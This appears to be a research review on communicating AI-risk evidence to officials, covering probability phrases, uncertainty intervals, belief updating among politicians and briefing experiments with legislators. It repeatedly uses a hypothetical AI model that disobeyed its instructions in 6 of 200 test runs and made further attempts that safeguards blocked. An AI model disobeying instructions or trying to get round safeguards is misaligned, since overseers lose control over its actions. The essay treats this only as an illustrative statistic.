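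Policymakers' estimates of the effects were 22% higher when the researcher slanted the message to persuade them. Each question had a correct answer, so the slanted messages made their estimates less accurate. Words seemed to mislead the policymakers more than numbers did, but with only 57 responses to compare, the difference could have been due to chance.

The red-ball experiment gives clearer evidence. When the sender wanted the receiver to be accurate, receivers' guesses were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points if they were given a number and 8.7 if they were given words. When the sender wanted to persuade, the errors rose to 12.9 and 26.1 points. Telling receivers about the sender's motive made little difference, so an official who knows that a briefer has an interest in the outcome may still not allow enough for it.

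The study does not show how often experts try to persuade in practice, and most kept their numbers close to the truth even with a bonus at stake. All the messages were written, so it is an inference that spoken briefings invite the same behaviour. This seems reasonable because speakers have more excuses for leaving out the figure. They may not have it to hand, and "quite rarely" sounds normal in conversation. Briefings also often leave no full record, so a vague phrase is hard to quote back later, but a listener can ask how many times something happened and out of how many.

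Probability words can also imply advice. "There is a chance that the model will disobey" suggests caution, while "it is unlikely that the model will disobey" suggests going ahead, though both fit a rate of 3%. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* reports an experiment in which words conveyed such implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed the probability, while numbers conveyed the probability more clearly than the recommendations. An adviser who wants to recommend a delay should give the number, then openly recommend the delay.

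### Frequencies and icons

Frequencies may be easier to understand than percentages because they show what the writer counted. In a 2011 review of 35 studies for Cochrane, an organisation that synthesises medical evidence, Akl and colleagues found that health professionals and consumers understood frequencies better than probabilities. They also found that relative figures, such as "67% higher", were more persuasive than absolute ones but no better understood. None of the studies involved policymakers.

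A percentage can mislead even experienced readers if they do not know what it is a percentage of. In *Communicating evidence in icons and summary formats for policymakers*, Brick and Freeman (2021) tested 452 users of Britain's What Works Centres, which summarise evidence about public policies, and 252 members of the public. About 12% of the What Works users were policymakers, and many others put policy into practice. One question showed a real summary that rated a conservation measure "Effectiveness: 67%". The figure was a score combining experts' views on effectiveness, certainty and harm. Only 6% of the What Works users chose that answer from five options, fewer than if they had guessed at random. The most common mistake was thinking that the measure works 67 times out of 100.

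A safety report that gave a model a "risk score of 3%" could cause the same mistake. "6 of 200 test runs" is much harder to misread this way.

Most of Brick and Freeman's test concerned the small icons the centres use to rate how well a policy works and how good the evidence for it is. Participants guessed what the icons meant without labels, and comprehension was often below 50%. Among the What Works users, 63% understood the best effectiveness icon, but only 12% realised that a padlock stood for the quality of the evidence. The most common guess was data security. Far more, 63%, understood a microscope as the symbol for evidence quality.

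Labels would have raised these scores considerably. The results may not represent the centres' users well, because only about 2% of people who opened the newsletters clicked on the survey, and about half of those who started it did not finish. But the What Works users scored only slightly higher than the public across all the questions (51% against 48%), so familiarity with evidence summaries does not seem to make the meaning of symbols obvious. A red, amber or green light on the front of a system card would need an explanation beside it.

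These icons differ from the 200 squares in the earlier table, which form an icon array. Each square in the array stands for one run, so readers can count the failures and see how many runs went well. The test of padlocks and microscopes therefore provides little evidence about icon arrays. An array still needs a caption explaining what each square represents, because readers who assume that each one is a user will draw the wrong conclusion. An array also makes the result look exact. A designer could colour 2 squares dark red and the next 10 pale red to show an interval of 2 to 12 failures, but readers might take the pale squares for a milder kind of failure.

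### Stating how uncertain an estimate is

Officials may not ask how uncertain an estimate is, even if they care about the quality of the evidence. The What Works users in Brick and Freeman's survey ranked the quality of evidence second in importance among 13 kinds of information, and the uncertainty around the estimate eleventh. Presenters may also worry that admitting doubt will make people trust them less, but Brick and Freeman cite 2019 research showing that this does not always happen.

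AI researchers often don't report the uncertainty in their results. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether hiring software treats groups of applicants fairly. Of the 28 sets of results it examined, 21 gave single figures with no measure of how much these might vary. The review covered academic research on one subject, so it cannot show how often developers' safety reports omit uncertainty.

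Even a correct interval can make a result look more certain than it is. Wilson and colleagues reanalysed tests in which an AI model ranked equally qualified job applicants. They first counted a ranking as discriminatory if one group's selection rate was less than 80% of the other's, a common rule in American employment law, and found that 55% of the rankings were discriminatory, with a 95% interval of 54% to 57%. When they used another common cut-off, of about 67%, the figure fell by almost 35 points to 21%, even though the first interval was less than 3 points wide.

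The result of 6 in 200 could depend just as much on what the developer counts. If the model had tried to disobey in another 14 runs but safeguards had blocked it, counting those attempts would raise the rate from 3% to 10%, well outside the reported interval. A careful report would give both figures and explain the difference.

Wilson and colleagues recommend adding a statement of how strong the underlying knowledge is, such as "weak", "moderate" or "strong", with reasons. They also propose a one-page "AI Risk Report Card" that includes this information. Nobody has yet shown that it improves comprehension, and "weak" could be as open to interpretation as "unlikely".

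Explaining risks in more detail does not necessarily help people act on them. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 American adults examples of chatbots answering health questions. One group saw only the standard warning that AI can make mistakes. The others first read a series of cards describing particular risks, with examples, and some also read how chatbots produce errors.

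The cards lowered trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a 5-point scale. They did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot (3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, not a significant difference). People who already knew more about AI became more confident after reading about the risks, though Zhou and colleagues measured this knowledge with only two questions.

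Lower trust is a change in attitude that may or may not be an improvement. The experiment did not test what people understood or whether they could tell a safe use from a dangerous one. A briefing that only makes a minister more suspicious of AI could have the same weakness, because the minister also needs to know which uses are riskier and what evidence would justify more or less trust.

### A single number for catastrophe

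Estimates such as Dario Amodei's 1 in 4 chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" are the hardest to convey in words, numbers or graphics, because they can't be checked against the frequency of past catastrophes.

The main argument for giving a number is that the alternatives are worse. Two experts might both tell a committee that catastrophe is "a serious possibility" when one means 2% and the other 40%, and nobody would notice the disagreement. Numbers also help officials compare precautions. A measure that cuts the risk by a tenth prevents a hundred times as much expected harm when the risk is 20% as when it is 0.2%. A number may also be closer to what experts think, if they slant their words more readily than their numbers.

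The main argument against giving a number is that people may give it too much weight. Flam (2024), in *Trying to quantify everything is hurting our decisions*, describes research showing that people give more weight to fairly trivial information with a number attached than to more relevant information without one. A guess of 25% could therefore outweigh a careful written explanation of why nobody knows the probability. But leaving the number out has a similar drawback. If a briefing gives a failure rate of 3% for a test but describes the chance of catastrophe only in words, officials may concentrate on the test because it has a number.

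Another objection is that the estimates are often too vague to mean much. "Really, really badly" could mean anything from mass unemployment to human extinction, at any time in the future. Two people who both say 25% may have different events in mind. Budescu and colleagues advise authors to define an event as precisely as possible before giving its probability.

There is also no good way to check such estimates. If a forecaster gives each of 100 separate events a 25% chance, officials can check whether about 25 of them happen. With a single catastrophe, neither outcome would show that 25% was wrong. They can look at how well the same expert has predicted smaller things, such as the next year's test results or security incidents, but an expert who predicts those well could still be badly wrong about extinction.

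Experts should probably give a number when officials ask for one, but never on its own. Wilson and colleagues suggest expressing such beliefs as a range. An expert might say, "I put the chance that AI causes more than a million deaths by 2040 at between 2% and 20%. That is my judgement from weak evidence, and nobody has measured it." A journalist or busy adviser may still shorten this to "1 in 10", which is easier to quote.

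A panel should be especially careful about combining its members' estimates. If one member says 1% and another says 25%, the average is 13%, which neither of them believes. If the panel reported both figures, with each member's main reason, officials would see how far apart the members are and what they disagree about.

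## How officials differ from participants in laboratory studies

Most of the experiments on reading, listening and probability phrases used students or online volunteers, who had no authority over the subject and little to lose by changing their minds. Experiments with officials suggest that they make many of the same mistakes. However, climate negotiators gave new evidence less weight than students did, and a technique that reduces bias in the public increased it in politicians.

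### Three differences that could matter

Officials often have strong beliefs about a subject before they see new evidence. A minister who has spent ten years on technology policy has heard many forecasts, including some that proved wrong, and may reasonably want more than one test result before changing their mind. A student who has just learned about sandboxes has much less to weigh the result against.

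Power may also make people overconfident. Bosetti, Weber and colleagues, in *COP21 Climate Negotiators’ Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, cite earlier research in which people who were confident in their own judgement took less advice. They suggest that a sense of power or expertise may raise that confidence.

Finally, many officials have a public position to defend. A legislator who has told voters that AI testing laws are unnecessary would suffer politically for saying otherwise. Such a legislator might misread a worrying result, or might understand it, privately change their mind and still give the old answer. Researchers cannot tell which happened from a survey that records only the answer.

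### How much weight people give to evidence

Researchers often describe a change of belief as a weighted average:

new belief = (1 − w) × prior belief + w × presented estimate

The weight, w, is 0 for someone who ignores the evidence and 1 for someone who adopts it completely. Suppose a minister puts the probability of a risk at 10% and an expert panel puts it at 40%. If the minister gives the panel's estimate a weight of 0.3, the minister's new estimate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 40%, or 19%.

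Updating is conservative when people give evidence less weight than its precision justifies, so whether 0.3 is too low depends on how precise each estimate is. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the correct weight on the panel's estimate is the variance of the prior belief divided by the sum of the two variances. A minister whose own estimate has a standard deviation of 10 points, facing a panel estimate with one of 15, should use a weight of 100 / (100 + 225), or about 0.3. If the minister's standard deviation were only 5 points, the correct weight would be 0.1 and the new belief 13%.

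Like other measures of opinion change, the weight does not show whether someone understood the estimate.

### Climate negotiators in Paris

Bosetti and colleagues interviewed 217 people at COP21, the 2015 UN climate conference. About half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegation. The paper calls the rest policymakers too, but the questionnaire's list of roles included researchers, journalists and staff of campaign groups, so some may not have held office.

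Each person estimated the probability that, if countries carried out their pledges, global warming by 2100 would be below 2°C, 2–3°C, 3–4°C, or above 4°C. The interviewers then showed them one possible path for global emissions, with a chart of the warming that 30 climate models predicted for it, and asked for the four probabilities again.

Each person was randomly assigned one of three versions of the chart. All three had a box covering the middle 90% of the predictions, with a line at the average. One version showed only the box, another added a dot for each model that fell outside it, and the third showed a dot for every model.

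After seeing the chart, 19% of policymakers adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change any of their four answers. On average, the new answers were closer to the policymakers' prior beliefs than to the forecast.

The researchers repeated the experiment with European MBA students who had spent months preparing to play delegates in a simulated negotiation. The paper gives the number of students as 140 in its main text and 113 in its methods section. The students started with beliefs similar to the officials' but moved closer to the forecast, and 25% adopted it almost exactly.

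Showing every model's estimate made policymakers about 16 percentage points more likely to move towards the forecast for any given temperature range, but had no significant effect on students. This contrast is tentative because the difference between the two groups was significant only at the 10% level in the main analysis. The effect on policymakers was also no longer significant when measured by the overall distance between their answers and the forecast.

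The dots may have helped people see that most of the models agreed. They probably did not work by increasing trust, because policymakers rated the three charts as equally credible. An AI advisory panel could plot one dot for each member's estimate, but the dots might have the opposite effect if the members disagreed widely.

Only 18% of policymakers gave prior probabilities that summed to 100%, although the four temperature ranges covered every possibility. If someone answered 40%, 50%, 30% and 20%, for a total of 140%, the researchers would have rescaled the first answer to 29%. The students did not differ significantly from the policymakers, and Bosetti and colleagues cite similar results for doctors, lawyers and options traders. So when a minister puts the chance of an AI disaster at 20%, an adviser should ask what the other 80% consists of before relying on the figure.

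Bosetti and colleagues offered three explanations for why policymakers changed their answers less than students did, but could not establish which was right. One is that policymakers were more confident in their prior beliefs, with a median rating of 5 out of 7 compared with 4 for students. But among negotiators, confidence was unrelated to how far their final answers were from the forecast, so confidence can't be the whole explanation.

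Another possibility is that negotiators avoided giving answers that conflicted with their country's position. Their answers were further from the forecast than those of the other policymakers, which fits this explanation.

Policymakers may also have answered a different question. The interviewers asked how much warming would follow from one emissions path, but some people may have said how much warming they expected. An expert who thought emissions would rise faster would then give higher numbers without rejecting the climate models. The same confusion could easily arise in an AI briefing. An expert might ask how likely serious harm would be if a model's safeguards failed. An official who trusts the safeguards may answer "very unlikely" and appear to have ignored the evidence.

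### Good news and confidence intervals

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) compared officials with other professionals who use research. They surveyed 400 people at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops, at the banks' headquarters and by video call. About a fifth were government policymakers, and the rest were researchers or staff of aid organisations.

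Respondents assigned probabilities to the possible effects of a hypothetical programme to raise school enrolment. They then saw two invented study results, which on balance were either better or worse than they had expected. The results had narrow confidence intervals, wide ones or none.

Policymakers started with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they reported knowing less about the programmes. A strong prior belief therefore does not always reflect experience with the evidence.

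Across all the groups, people gave more weight to good news than to bad, by 0.17 in one analysis. The difference was smaller and not statistically significant when Vivalt and Coville counted only weights between 0 and 1, the range that makes sense for a weighted average. Only 55% of responses fell in that range, so many people may have misunderstood the task or found the sliders hard to use.

People also seemed to take too little account of the width of the confidence intervals, but this result was significant in only one of three analyses. Vivalt and Coville calculated that both biases together would lead a typical respondent who read six studies to expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 points instead of 4.1. The respondent's 95% range would be 2.2 points wide instead of 3.2.

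Policymakers did not differ significantly from researchers, aid staff or online workers in either bias, though the survey included so few policymakers that it could have missed a moderate difference. Still, it provides no evidence that officials are much worse than other people at interpreting uncertain results, or that researchers are free of these biases.

In a follow-up, 877 online workers offered more for a study result with a 99% confidence interval than for one with a 95% interval, even when both conveyed the same precision. They distinguished better between precise and imprecise studies when they were given sample sizes instead of intervals. This may be another reason to give officials the number of test runs as well as the range.

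Brazilian officials handled evidence better than Vivalt and Coville's results suggest. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which 900 municipal officials, about half of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores in their own municipality. Most then learned the result of a real trial, along with its location and sample size.

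The officials' new estimates fell between their prior beliefs and the trial's result, and the officials gave more weight to larger trials. They responded about equally to good and bad news. Telling some of them that left-wing governments had backed such programmes had no detectable effect on how left-wing or right-wing officials responded.

The two studies may disagree partly because the Brazilian officials saw sample sizes, while Vivalt and Coville's respondents saw intervals. The larger trials also happened to find smaller effects, which may be another reason the officials gave them more weight. Early childhood programmes are not very controversial in Brazil, so the experiment is a weak test of how partisanship affects officials' use of evidence.

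Hjort and colleagues also tested whether research changes policy. They invited 881 mayors at a conference to a session on tax reminder letters, which had increased payments in trials, and compared them with 937 mayors they had not invited. The 45-minute session consisted of a presentation, questions and a printed brief.

Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to use such letters, from a base of 32%. The 95% interval runs from about zero to 21 points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised adoption by about 4 points.

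Adopting a policy does not show that a mayor understood the trials, and the study design cannot separate the effects of the talk, the questions and the brief. Reminder letters are also easy to introduce. A mayor can decide to use them after learning in one session that they work and cost little, but few decisions about frontier AI are that simple.

### Explaining where a number came from

Evidence can stay in officials' minds longer when it comes with a plain account of the research method. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, asked 2,079 American state and local education officials to predict how much charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, would raise maths scores in one city. One group then saw a prediction by other policymakers, a second saw an estimate by researchers, a third saw that estimate with a short explanation of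 how admission lotteries had let researchers compare similar pupils, and a control group saw nothing.

| Information shown | Weight at once | Weight six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' estimate | 35.5% | 7.2% |
| Researchers' estimate with explanation | 34.3% | 20.2% |

The officials initially gave 24.8% weight to the other policymakers' prediction, less than they gave to the researchers' estimate. The explanation made almost no difference at first, but six weeks later the officials who had read it gave the estimate nearly three times as much weight as those who had seen only the number. An official who initially expected a gain of 0.03 standard deviations and saw the researchers' figure of 0.25 would have raised their expectation to about 0.11. Six weeks later, that official would have expected a gain of 0.07 with the explanation and 0.05 without it.

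Officials who were less certain of their prior beliefs changed them more, as the formula predicts. Officials could therefore be more open to evidence about AI systems than about schools, if they have not yet formed firm views on AI. But when officials later ranked priorities for their own education agencies, those who had seen the estimate and explanation did not rank charter schools significantly higher, even though their beliefs had changed.

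Training may help in a similar way. For *Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2021) gave newly recruited senior officials in Pakistan ("deputy ministers" in the paper) a course based on either a textbook about cause and effect or a self-help book. The officials later chose between treating schoolchildren for parasitic worms and building school computer labs, then read a summary of a trial on the long-term benefits of treatment. After they read it, the share choosing treatment rose from 40% to 80% among those who had studied cause and effect. Those who had studied the self-help book did not shift similarly.

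The course included lectures, essays and a workshop, which is far more than most ministers would have time for. Nakajima's officials and the Brazilian mayors changed their beliefs without such a course, so it is not always necessary.

Officials can still overlook the quality of evidence when a result is impressive. In *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, Harvard, July 2026), 1,713 American local government employees saw tables comparing two hypothetical programmes on 15 features. They were 28 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect than one with no effect. Evidence from a randomised experiment rather than a focus group raised recommendations by only 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant, and a sample of 5,000 people rather than 20 raised them by 3.2 points.

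Participants also rated a study with a large effect as more rigorous than one with no effect, by 0.33 standard deviations, even though the researchers had varied the size of the effect independently of the method. They were over 10 points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave the effect as a percentage change instead of a change in percentage points.

Nakajima's officials cared more about sample size, and were 10.9 percentage points more likely to choose a study of 2,000 students than one of 500. They chose between studies without seeing the results, so they could not be distracted by a large effect. Neither group showed a significant preference for randomised experiments. A safety report might describe how the developer ran a test before giving the failure rate, so that readers judge the method before they know whether they like the result.

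The Harvard results may not apply to senior decision-makers. Only 0.7% of the people Spohn and colleagues emailed took part, and just 2.5% of the participants were elected officials.

### Politicians and unwelcome numbers

Two Danish studies tested whether politicians could read a simple table correctly, which is a closer measure of comprehension than a change in belief. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2017) examined motivated reasoning, the tendency to interpret information in ways that support one's existing beliefs. The survey went to every city councillor in Denmark, and 954 responded.

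In one experiment, councillors saw how many parents were satisfied and dissatisfied with each of two schools, and said which school performed better. One school had a satisfaction rate of 84% and the other 75%, but the councillors had to work out the rates from the raw counts. Some councillors saw the schools labelled A and B, while others were told that one was public and the other private. Public versus private schooling is a contested political issue in Denmark.

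When the labels were political, councillors made more mistakes if the right answer conflicted with their views on private provision. According to Aarhus BSS's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*, experiments on road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery showed the same pattern, and the results for ordinary voters were largely the same.

Baekgaard and colleagues found that politicians' prior attitudes influenced their answers more when the table contained more evidence pointing to the same conclusion. They had expected more evidence to weaken this influence. If this applies to AI, adding five more test results to a briefing might not persuade a legislator who has already rejected the first.

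Christensen and Moynihan (2024) used a similar table about two providers of care for the elderly. They estimated that politicians chose the better provider 92% of the time when the figures fully supported their views and 57% when the figures most contradicted them. The estimates for the public were 83% and 32%. The difference between politicians and the public was not significant. Political attitudes did not have this effect when the labels were neutral, so poor arithmetic cannot explain it.

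Christensen and Moynihan then told some participants that they would have to justify their answers. Research on the public had suggested that this makes people more careful, and members of the public did rely less on their attitudes, but politicians relied on theirs more. Lack of effort does not explain this result, because in a separate experiment both groups put more effort into examining the information when they expected to justify their answers. The politicians may have used the extra effort to defend the position they already held.

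These results come from local politicians in one country, and both papers appear to use the same 2014 survey, so their findings are not fully independent. People also do not always resist unwelcome evidence. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* cites several experiments in which partisans moved towards information that contradicted their opinions.

People may be more prone to motivated reasoning about AI risk because the subject is difficult. *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (Cefala, Kartal and colleagues, 2026), a survey experiment on politicised subjects such as climate change and public health, found more motivated reasoning on more complex topics. Greater cognitive ability helped people judge news accurately overall but worsened the bias on some topics, so a clever minister will not necessarily read a system card accurately.

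### Which findings carry over to AI risk

Laboratory findings about misreading numbers probably apply to officials. Negotiators were no better than students at giving probabilities that summed to 100%, and policymakers were not significantly better than online workers at interpreting confidence intervals. Holding office is also unlikely to change how much speech a person can keep in mind at once, so ministers who read difficult material should still understand it better than if they had heard it.

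It is hard to predict from laboratory studies how much a message will change officials' opinions. A message that shifts students' opinions by 10 points may shift a minister's by two, because the minister has firmer beliefs or a position to protect. It is also uncertain whether findings about source cues apply to officials. Officials in an earlier choice experiment gave great weight to a local expert's recommendation, but a legislator who has known a witness for years may rely on that person in ways that a student judging a stranger would not.

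Techniques for improving understanding most need testing on officials, because those that work on the public can fail or backfire with officials. In teach-back, for example, an expert might ask a politician what they will tell colleagues about a 3% failure rate. This could help the expert find a misunderstanding, or it could prompt the politician to prepare a defence of an existing position. Until someone tests this, it seems safer for the expert to ask in private what the number means before asking what the politician thinks of it.

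The Danish design would be fairly easy to adapt. Researchers could tell legislators that one model misbehaved in 12 of 400 runs and another in 10 of 200, then ask which had the lower failure rate. The first model did, at 3% compared with 5%, despite failing more times in total. Half the legislators would see the models labelled A and B. The others would learn that one came from a company subject to compulsory testing and the other from a company that tests voluntarily, with these descriptions swapped at random. If supporters and opponents of regulation made different mistakes only when they saw the company descriptions, clearer tables alone would not prevent those mistakes.

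## Briefings of legislators and officials

An expert briefing an official has to cut a long report down to a few minutes. The official remembers only part of what was said, and colleagues may hear only the official's version. Field experiments suggest that briefings can change which bills legislators support, but they did not measure whether the legislators understood the bills better.

### From preparation to retelling

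Suppose an expert has 15 minutes to brief a legislator on the hypothetical test in which a model disobeyed its instructions in 6 of 200 runs. The description of the result could easily lose detail at each step.

| Step | What remains of the result | What has been lost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's report | 6 of 200 test runs (3%, interval 1% to 6%), with the tasks and safeguards described | Nothing yet |
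| Expert's slide | "Disobeyed in 3% of test runs (1% to 6%)" | The count, the tasks and the safeguards |
| Expert's spoken summary | "In testing, it disobeyed about 3% of the time" | The range |
| Staffer's note | "Disobeys 3% of the time" | That this was a test |
| Legislator to a colleague | "It goes rogue 3% of the time" | What the model actually did |

Some of these losses are harmless. A legislator doesn't need the list of tasks, but a colleague who never hears the word "test" will probably think the model disobeys 3% of its users. If four people pass the result on and each has an 80% chance of mentioning the test, the last listener will hear about it only 41% of the time.

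Experts can't control how a legislator repeats their findings after a briefing, so it would help to give the legislator a sentence to repeat, written on paper. "In a test, the model broke its rules 6 times in 200" is short enough to remember and keeps the most important qualification, that this happened in a test.

### Slides and the Columbia accident

In a well-known case, a slide obscured a warning about the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam hit the shuttle's left wing during launch. While the crew was in orbit, engineers assessed whether the damage could be dangerous and presented their analysis to NASA managers on slides prepared by Boeing. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts.

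One slide had the heading "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration". This sounded reassuring because it meant that the method for predicting damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles had tended to overestimate it. But the last line of the slide gave the volume of the foam that hit the shuttle as 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 cubic inches in the tests. The foam was 640 times larger than the test pieces, so the tests gave little reason for reassurance.

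The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that lives were at risk. It drew on an analysis by Edward Tufte, a specialist in presenting data. The board also criticised NASA for using slides instead of technical papers, and described how explanations are left out as information moves up a hierarchy.

Tufte blamed PowerPoint for encouraging short, fragmented points. Jean-luc Doumont, a specialist in technical communication, replied in 2005 that the fault lay in how people wrote and used slides. The Columbia slide supports him to some extent, since the engineers could have written "The foam was 640 times larger than any we tested" at the top. A memo with the slide's original heading and last line could also have misled a busy manager.

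A better slide might not have saved Columbia's crew. The slide concerned the tiles, but the fatal hole was in the wing's carbon leading edge, and managers had already failed to pursue engineers' requests for pictures of the wing. Nobody tested what the managers understood from the slide, either. Still, the case suggests checking whether someone who read only the heading of a slide about an AI test would reach the wrong conclusion.

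### Zelizer's briefings of state legislators

*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes two field experiments on briefings in an unnamed American state legislature. Its members were part-time and had little staff support. Zelizer worked there as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators, and briefed their colleagues himself.

The first experiment covered 76 legislators, about three-quarters of the lower chamber, and 16 bills on veterans' affairs. Zelizer randomly chose four of the bills for each legislator and discussed them in a one-to-one meeting. He also gave the legislator a printed sheet on each of the four, listing the sponsors, the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost. One bill, for example, would have stopped military training courses from counting towards a limit beyond which students lost their scholarships, at a cost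 of more than $200,000 a year.

Zelizer said the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills, and he did not discuss what other politicians or interest groups thought of them. All 76 legislators agreed to meet, and he briefed 74 in person.

Legislators can cosponsor a bill to show their support publicly. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which Zelizer had been assigned to brief them (41 of 304 cases) and 8.1% of the others (74 of 912). The difference was 5.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.1 to 9.6. Every legislator had some bills in each group, so a general enthusiasm for veterans' bills cannot explain the difference.

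The briefings might have worked simply by telling legislators that the bills existed. Zelizer thought this unlikely, because the briefings had about the same effect on bills that reached the floor (5.8 points), where legislators would have heard of them anyway, as on bills that did not (5.2 points). However, only six bills reached the floor, so this comparison could have missed a fairly large difference.

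Briefings seemed to increase cosponsorship mainly among legislators who often supported the sponsor's other bills. Among legislators with an average record of supporting the sponsor, briefings roughly doubled the cosponsorship rate, from 5.1% to 10.7%. Briefings made little difference among those who rarely supported the sponsor. This fits the theory that people learn more from sources who share their views. But the briefing sheets displayed the sponsors' names prominently, so some legislators may have responded more to a familiar name than to the details of the bill.

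One of the 16 bills had a serious drafting error, and Zelizer's briefings on it were critical. Among legislators not assigned a briefing on it, 78% cosponsored the bill and 93% voted for it. Among those assigned a briefing, cosponsorship was 16 percentage points lower and support in the vote 17 points lower. Only the difference in votes was statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test. Zelizer also singled out this bill after the fact, which makes a chance result more likely.

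The flawed bill is some evidence that legislators did not simply approve whatever Zelizer brought them. However, the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote. Some legislators may have known this and still disliked the bill, while others may have voted against it because of an error that no longer existed. Asking legislators what the bill contained at the time of the vote would have helped distinguish these cases.

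Zelizer measured the positions that legislators took, not their comprehension. A legislator could have cosponsored a bill after noticing little more than the sponsor and the word "veterans". Zelizer remarks that legislators are more willing to accept information than to admit what they don't know, which may help explain why tests of their comprehension are so rare.

### When an officemate gets the briefing

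Most of the legislators shared an office suite with one or two others. This allowed Zelizer to study cue-taking, in which legislators follow a colleague's lead instead of studying a bill themselves. He had assigned briefings at random, so some legislators received no briefing on a bill while an officemate did. If these unbriefed legislators supported the bill more often than legislators in offices where nobody had been briefed, some influence must have passed between officemates.

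The following year Zelizer ran a second experiment with 81 legislators and 16 new bills. He never assigned two people in the same office to a briefing on the same bill, which gave him more cases in which only an officemate had been briefed. The table combines both experiments but leaves out legislators who had an office to themselves. The estimated effects adjust for differences between bills and between legislators, and the intervals are approximate.

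| Who was due a briefing on the bill | Cosponsorship rate | Estimated effect, percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.4% | – | – |
| Only the legislator | 20.8% | 4.5 | 0.8 to 8.2 |
| Only an officemate | 19.1% | 3.5 | 0.4 to 6.6 |
| Both | 19.7% | 11.8 | 6.1 to 17.5 |

The effects of a single briefing appear much larger in the raw rates than in Zelizer's estimates. In the second experiment, he had by chance briefed people more often on bills that were already popular, and the estimates correct for this.

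Briefing a legislator's officemate had nearly four-fifths of the effect of briefing the legislator. Zelizer could not tell how this influence worked, but the officemate might have explained the bill, recommended it or simply signed it first. The officemate effect came almost entirely from bills that reached the floor, where it was 8.6 points, compared with 0.3 for bills that failed in committee. Legislators may therefore look for cues mainly when they have to vote.

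The evidence for cue-taking is weaker than the combined figures suggest, because it depends on the second experiment. In the first, the estimated effect of an officemate's briefing was 0.0 points, with a standard error of 1.9.

The 11.8-point effect of briefing both people is larger than the 8 points expected from adding the two separate effects. If the effects were additive, a result this large would occur about 5% of the time. But the estimate comes from only 88 pairings of a legislator with a bill, all in the first experiment, and the raw cosponsorship rate was no higher when both people were briefed than when one was. The result is therefore only suggestive evidence that a briefing and a colleague's cue reinforce each other.

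If legislators also take cues from one another on AI, briefing one could influence several others who never hear the evidence. An expert who wants those colleagues to understand the risk, and not just copy a vote, should give the legislator something to pass on.

In the second experiment, an advocate for a veterans' interest group delivered some of the briefings instead of Zelizer. The advocate's briefings raised cosponsorship by an estimated 0.7 points, compared with 4.4 for Zelizer's that year. Legislators might have discounted the advocate more than a staffer from a bipartisan caucus because the advocate's support for veterans' bills was predictable.

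The data do not show that the advocate was less effective. Each estimate has a standard error of more than 3.5 points, so chance could easily explain the gap. Legislators whose officemates met the advocate also increased their cosponsorship by an estimated 4.4 points, which would be odd if the advocate's briefings had no influence. Even if the difference is real, it could have come from the two people's speaking skills rather than their jobs.

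Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change US senators' positions on a prominent issue such as healthcare reform. Veterans' bills had broad support and, in this state, no registered lobbyists. AI regulation has organised supporters and opponents, so a short briefing on it would probably influence votes less.

### Connecting researchers with Congress

Crowley and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a longer-term approach, the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, which connects researchers with US congressional offices working on child and family policy. According to their summary in The Living Library, the programme changed how much policymakers valued science, and the resulting legislation appeared to include more research evidence. Researchers also learned more about policy and became more involved in it.

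These results cover attitudes and the content of bills, not legislators' understanding. An office can value research and still misread a study, or cite one because it supports a position the legislator already held. Staff often draft the bills, so a bill that uses evidence better does not show that the legislator understood the evidence. The trial does suggest that regular contact can influence what an office produces, though a single meeting might not.

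### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI is a non-profit group that campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) describes briefing members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures for the group between late 2024 and May 2025. She estimates that 80% to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. Members of Parliament typically had three to five staffers, few of whom had time to research AI.

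The parliamentarians welcomed the chance to ask "silly questions", and the conversations brought out unspoken assumptions. One parliamentarian said that a company's board would stop it from building a dangerous system. García Martínez recommends asking people who say this whether boards always prevent harm. The question addresses the reason for their doubt, but it is leading and may produce agreement more than understanding.

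She also uses source cues. Because she lacks the authority to make a convincing case for extinction risk herself, she shows parliamentarians a 2023 statement calling for the risk to be treated as a global priority, signed by Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies. Some remarked that even Bill Gates was on the list. The signatures are good evidence that many experts are worried, but they do not explain why, and a parliamentarian may give more weight to a famous name than to a less familiar expert.

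García Martínez advises against dense technical detail because parliamentarians need to be able to explain their position to others. She prefers memorable lines such as "AI is grown, not built", meaning that developers train a model on data instead of programming each of its abilities. Such lines should be easier to repeat accurately. An expert could check whether someone has understood this one by asking why reading a model's code would not reveal everything it might do.

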